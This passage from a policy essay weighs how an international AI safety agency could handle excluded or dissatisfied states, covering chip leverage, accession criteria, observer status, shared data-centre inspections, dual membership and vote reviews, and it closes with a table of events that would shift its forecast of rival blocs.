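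The other argument for starting closed is that members who control the supply of advanced chips can demand a lot in return for them, and would lose that leverage if everyone could join immediately. This could work well on countries such as India or the Gulf states, which want American chips and expect to get them. It will probably work badly on China, which is already building its own chip industry. If China's lithography project succeeds, the members' leverage over the country may not last much beyond 2030.

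Amodei would reply that chip controls have done much to keep the United States ahead, and that selling chips to China would give up that lead. He and supporters of a broad agency therefore disagree about whether the allies should keep China as far behind as possible or give up some of their lead in exchange for being able to inspect Chinese data centres. People who think the worst danger is an authoritarian government with superior AI will prefer to keep the lead, while those more worried about losing control of AI will prefer inspections, because a Chinese accident would be just as harmful as an American one. Both worries are reasonable, and theories of international institutions offer no way to tell which is more serious.

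### Remedies

The usual remedies for exclusion would help different kinds of dissatisfied states, so an agency would need several of them.

Accession criteria are mainly for countries that the agency would otherwise bar. To be credible, they should concern things an applicant can change and inspectors can check, such as whether it reports large training runs. The agency's staff, not its members, should judge whether an applicant meets the criteria, and admission should follow within a fixed time unless a large majority of members objects. Assessing applicants would still require some judgement, as it did when members of the Missile Technology Control Regime doubted that China enforced its export rules. An AI agency could settle such doubts better by inspecting applicants before admitting them.

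Members give up little by granting observer status, and it suits countries with no frontier developers, which mostly need information and training. It would do less for China, which would hardly see a seat without a vote as a fair return for accepting limits. Observers might also remain observers indefinitely and never take on obligations. The WTO tries to prevent this by expecting most observer governments to begin accession talks within five years. An AI agency could go further and require observers to report their own large data centres from the start.

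Shared inspections are the most promising remedy because they deal directly with what the agency has to know. A country can accept them without joining, as India did with its civilian reactors. The United States and China could also inspect each other's data centres, or let two separate teams examine the same evidence. Military data centres would be the hardest part. An exemption like the one for India's military reactors could leave some of the most dangerous work uninspected.

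Allowing dual membership would spare smaller countries from choosing a bloc, but the State Department has taken the opposite position on Pax Silica. A safety agency would do better to regulate what its members do than which other bodies they join. Kazakhstan's membership of WAICO is no threat to anyone if inspectors can account for the chips in Kazakh data centres, but secretly moving those chips to another country would be a problem. Members of both bodies might also bring the two sets of rules closer together, as European governments did when they joined the AIIB.

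A guaranteed review of votes would help members with too little say, especially in a US–China core, but not a country that the agency had barred. A review also does not guarantee a change, since the IMF has to review its members' shares at least every five years and its 2010 reform was still long delayed. A stronger guarantee would make changes to votes take effect automatically unless a large majority voted to stop them. If the formula for votes depended on computing capacity, governments would gain influence by building more data centres, even though the agency was meant to restrain them.

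These remedies would probably satisfy most middle powers. For China, only credible admission or shared inspections would make much difference, and it might build its own organisation even then. The realistic aim is to make such an organisation compatible with common limits rather than to prevent it.

### Events that would change the forecast

| Event | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| China exports large numbers of its own AI chips without checking how buyers use them | Makes an unmonitored rival supply much more likely |
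| WAICO permits work that another safety body has banned | Shows that rules conflict where it matters most |
| The United States expels a country from Pax Silica for belonging to WAICO | Makes separate blocs more likely, because others would have to choose |
| Most WAICO members ratify the agreement and contribute to a budget | Makes a lasting rival organisation more likely, but not necessarily conflicting rules |
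| The United States and China share useful information during a real AI incident | Makes conflicting rules somewhat less likely |
| American and Chinese government institutes accept results from the same safety tests | Makes conflicting rules less likely |
| A club admits a country that is not an ally after it meets a published standard | Makes later offers of admission more believable |
| The United States and China each let outsiders monitor a large data centre | Greatly reduces the expectation of blocs that would defeat an agency |

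Several meetings could produce some of this evidence. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, and the United Nations will hold its next governmental dialogue on AI in New York in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Guterres's deadline for a universal framework is November 2027. If the United States and China both accepted a framework that provided for inspections, that would be important evidence against the prediction that a universal body would be weak. More signatures on a declaration would not be important evidence, because the governments that signed in Paris and Shanghai have so far given up very little.
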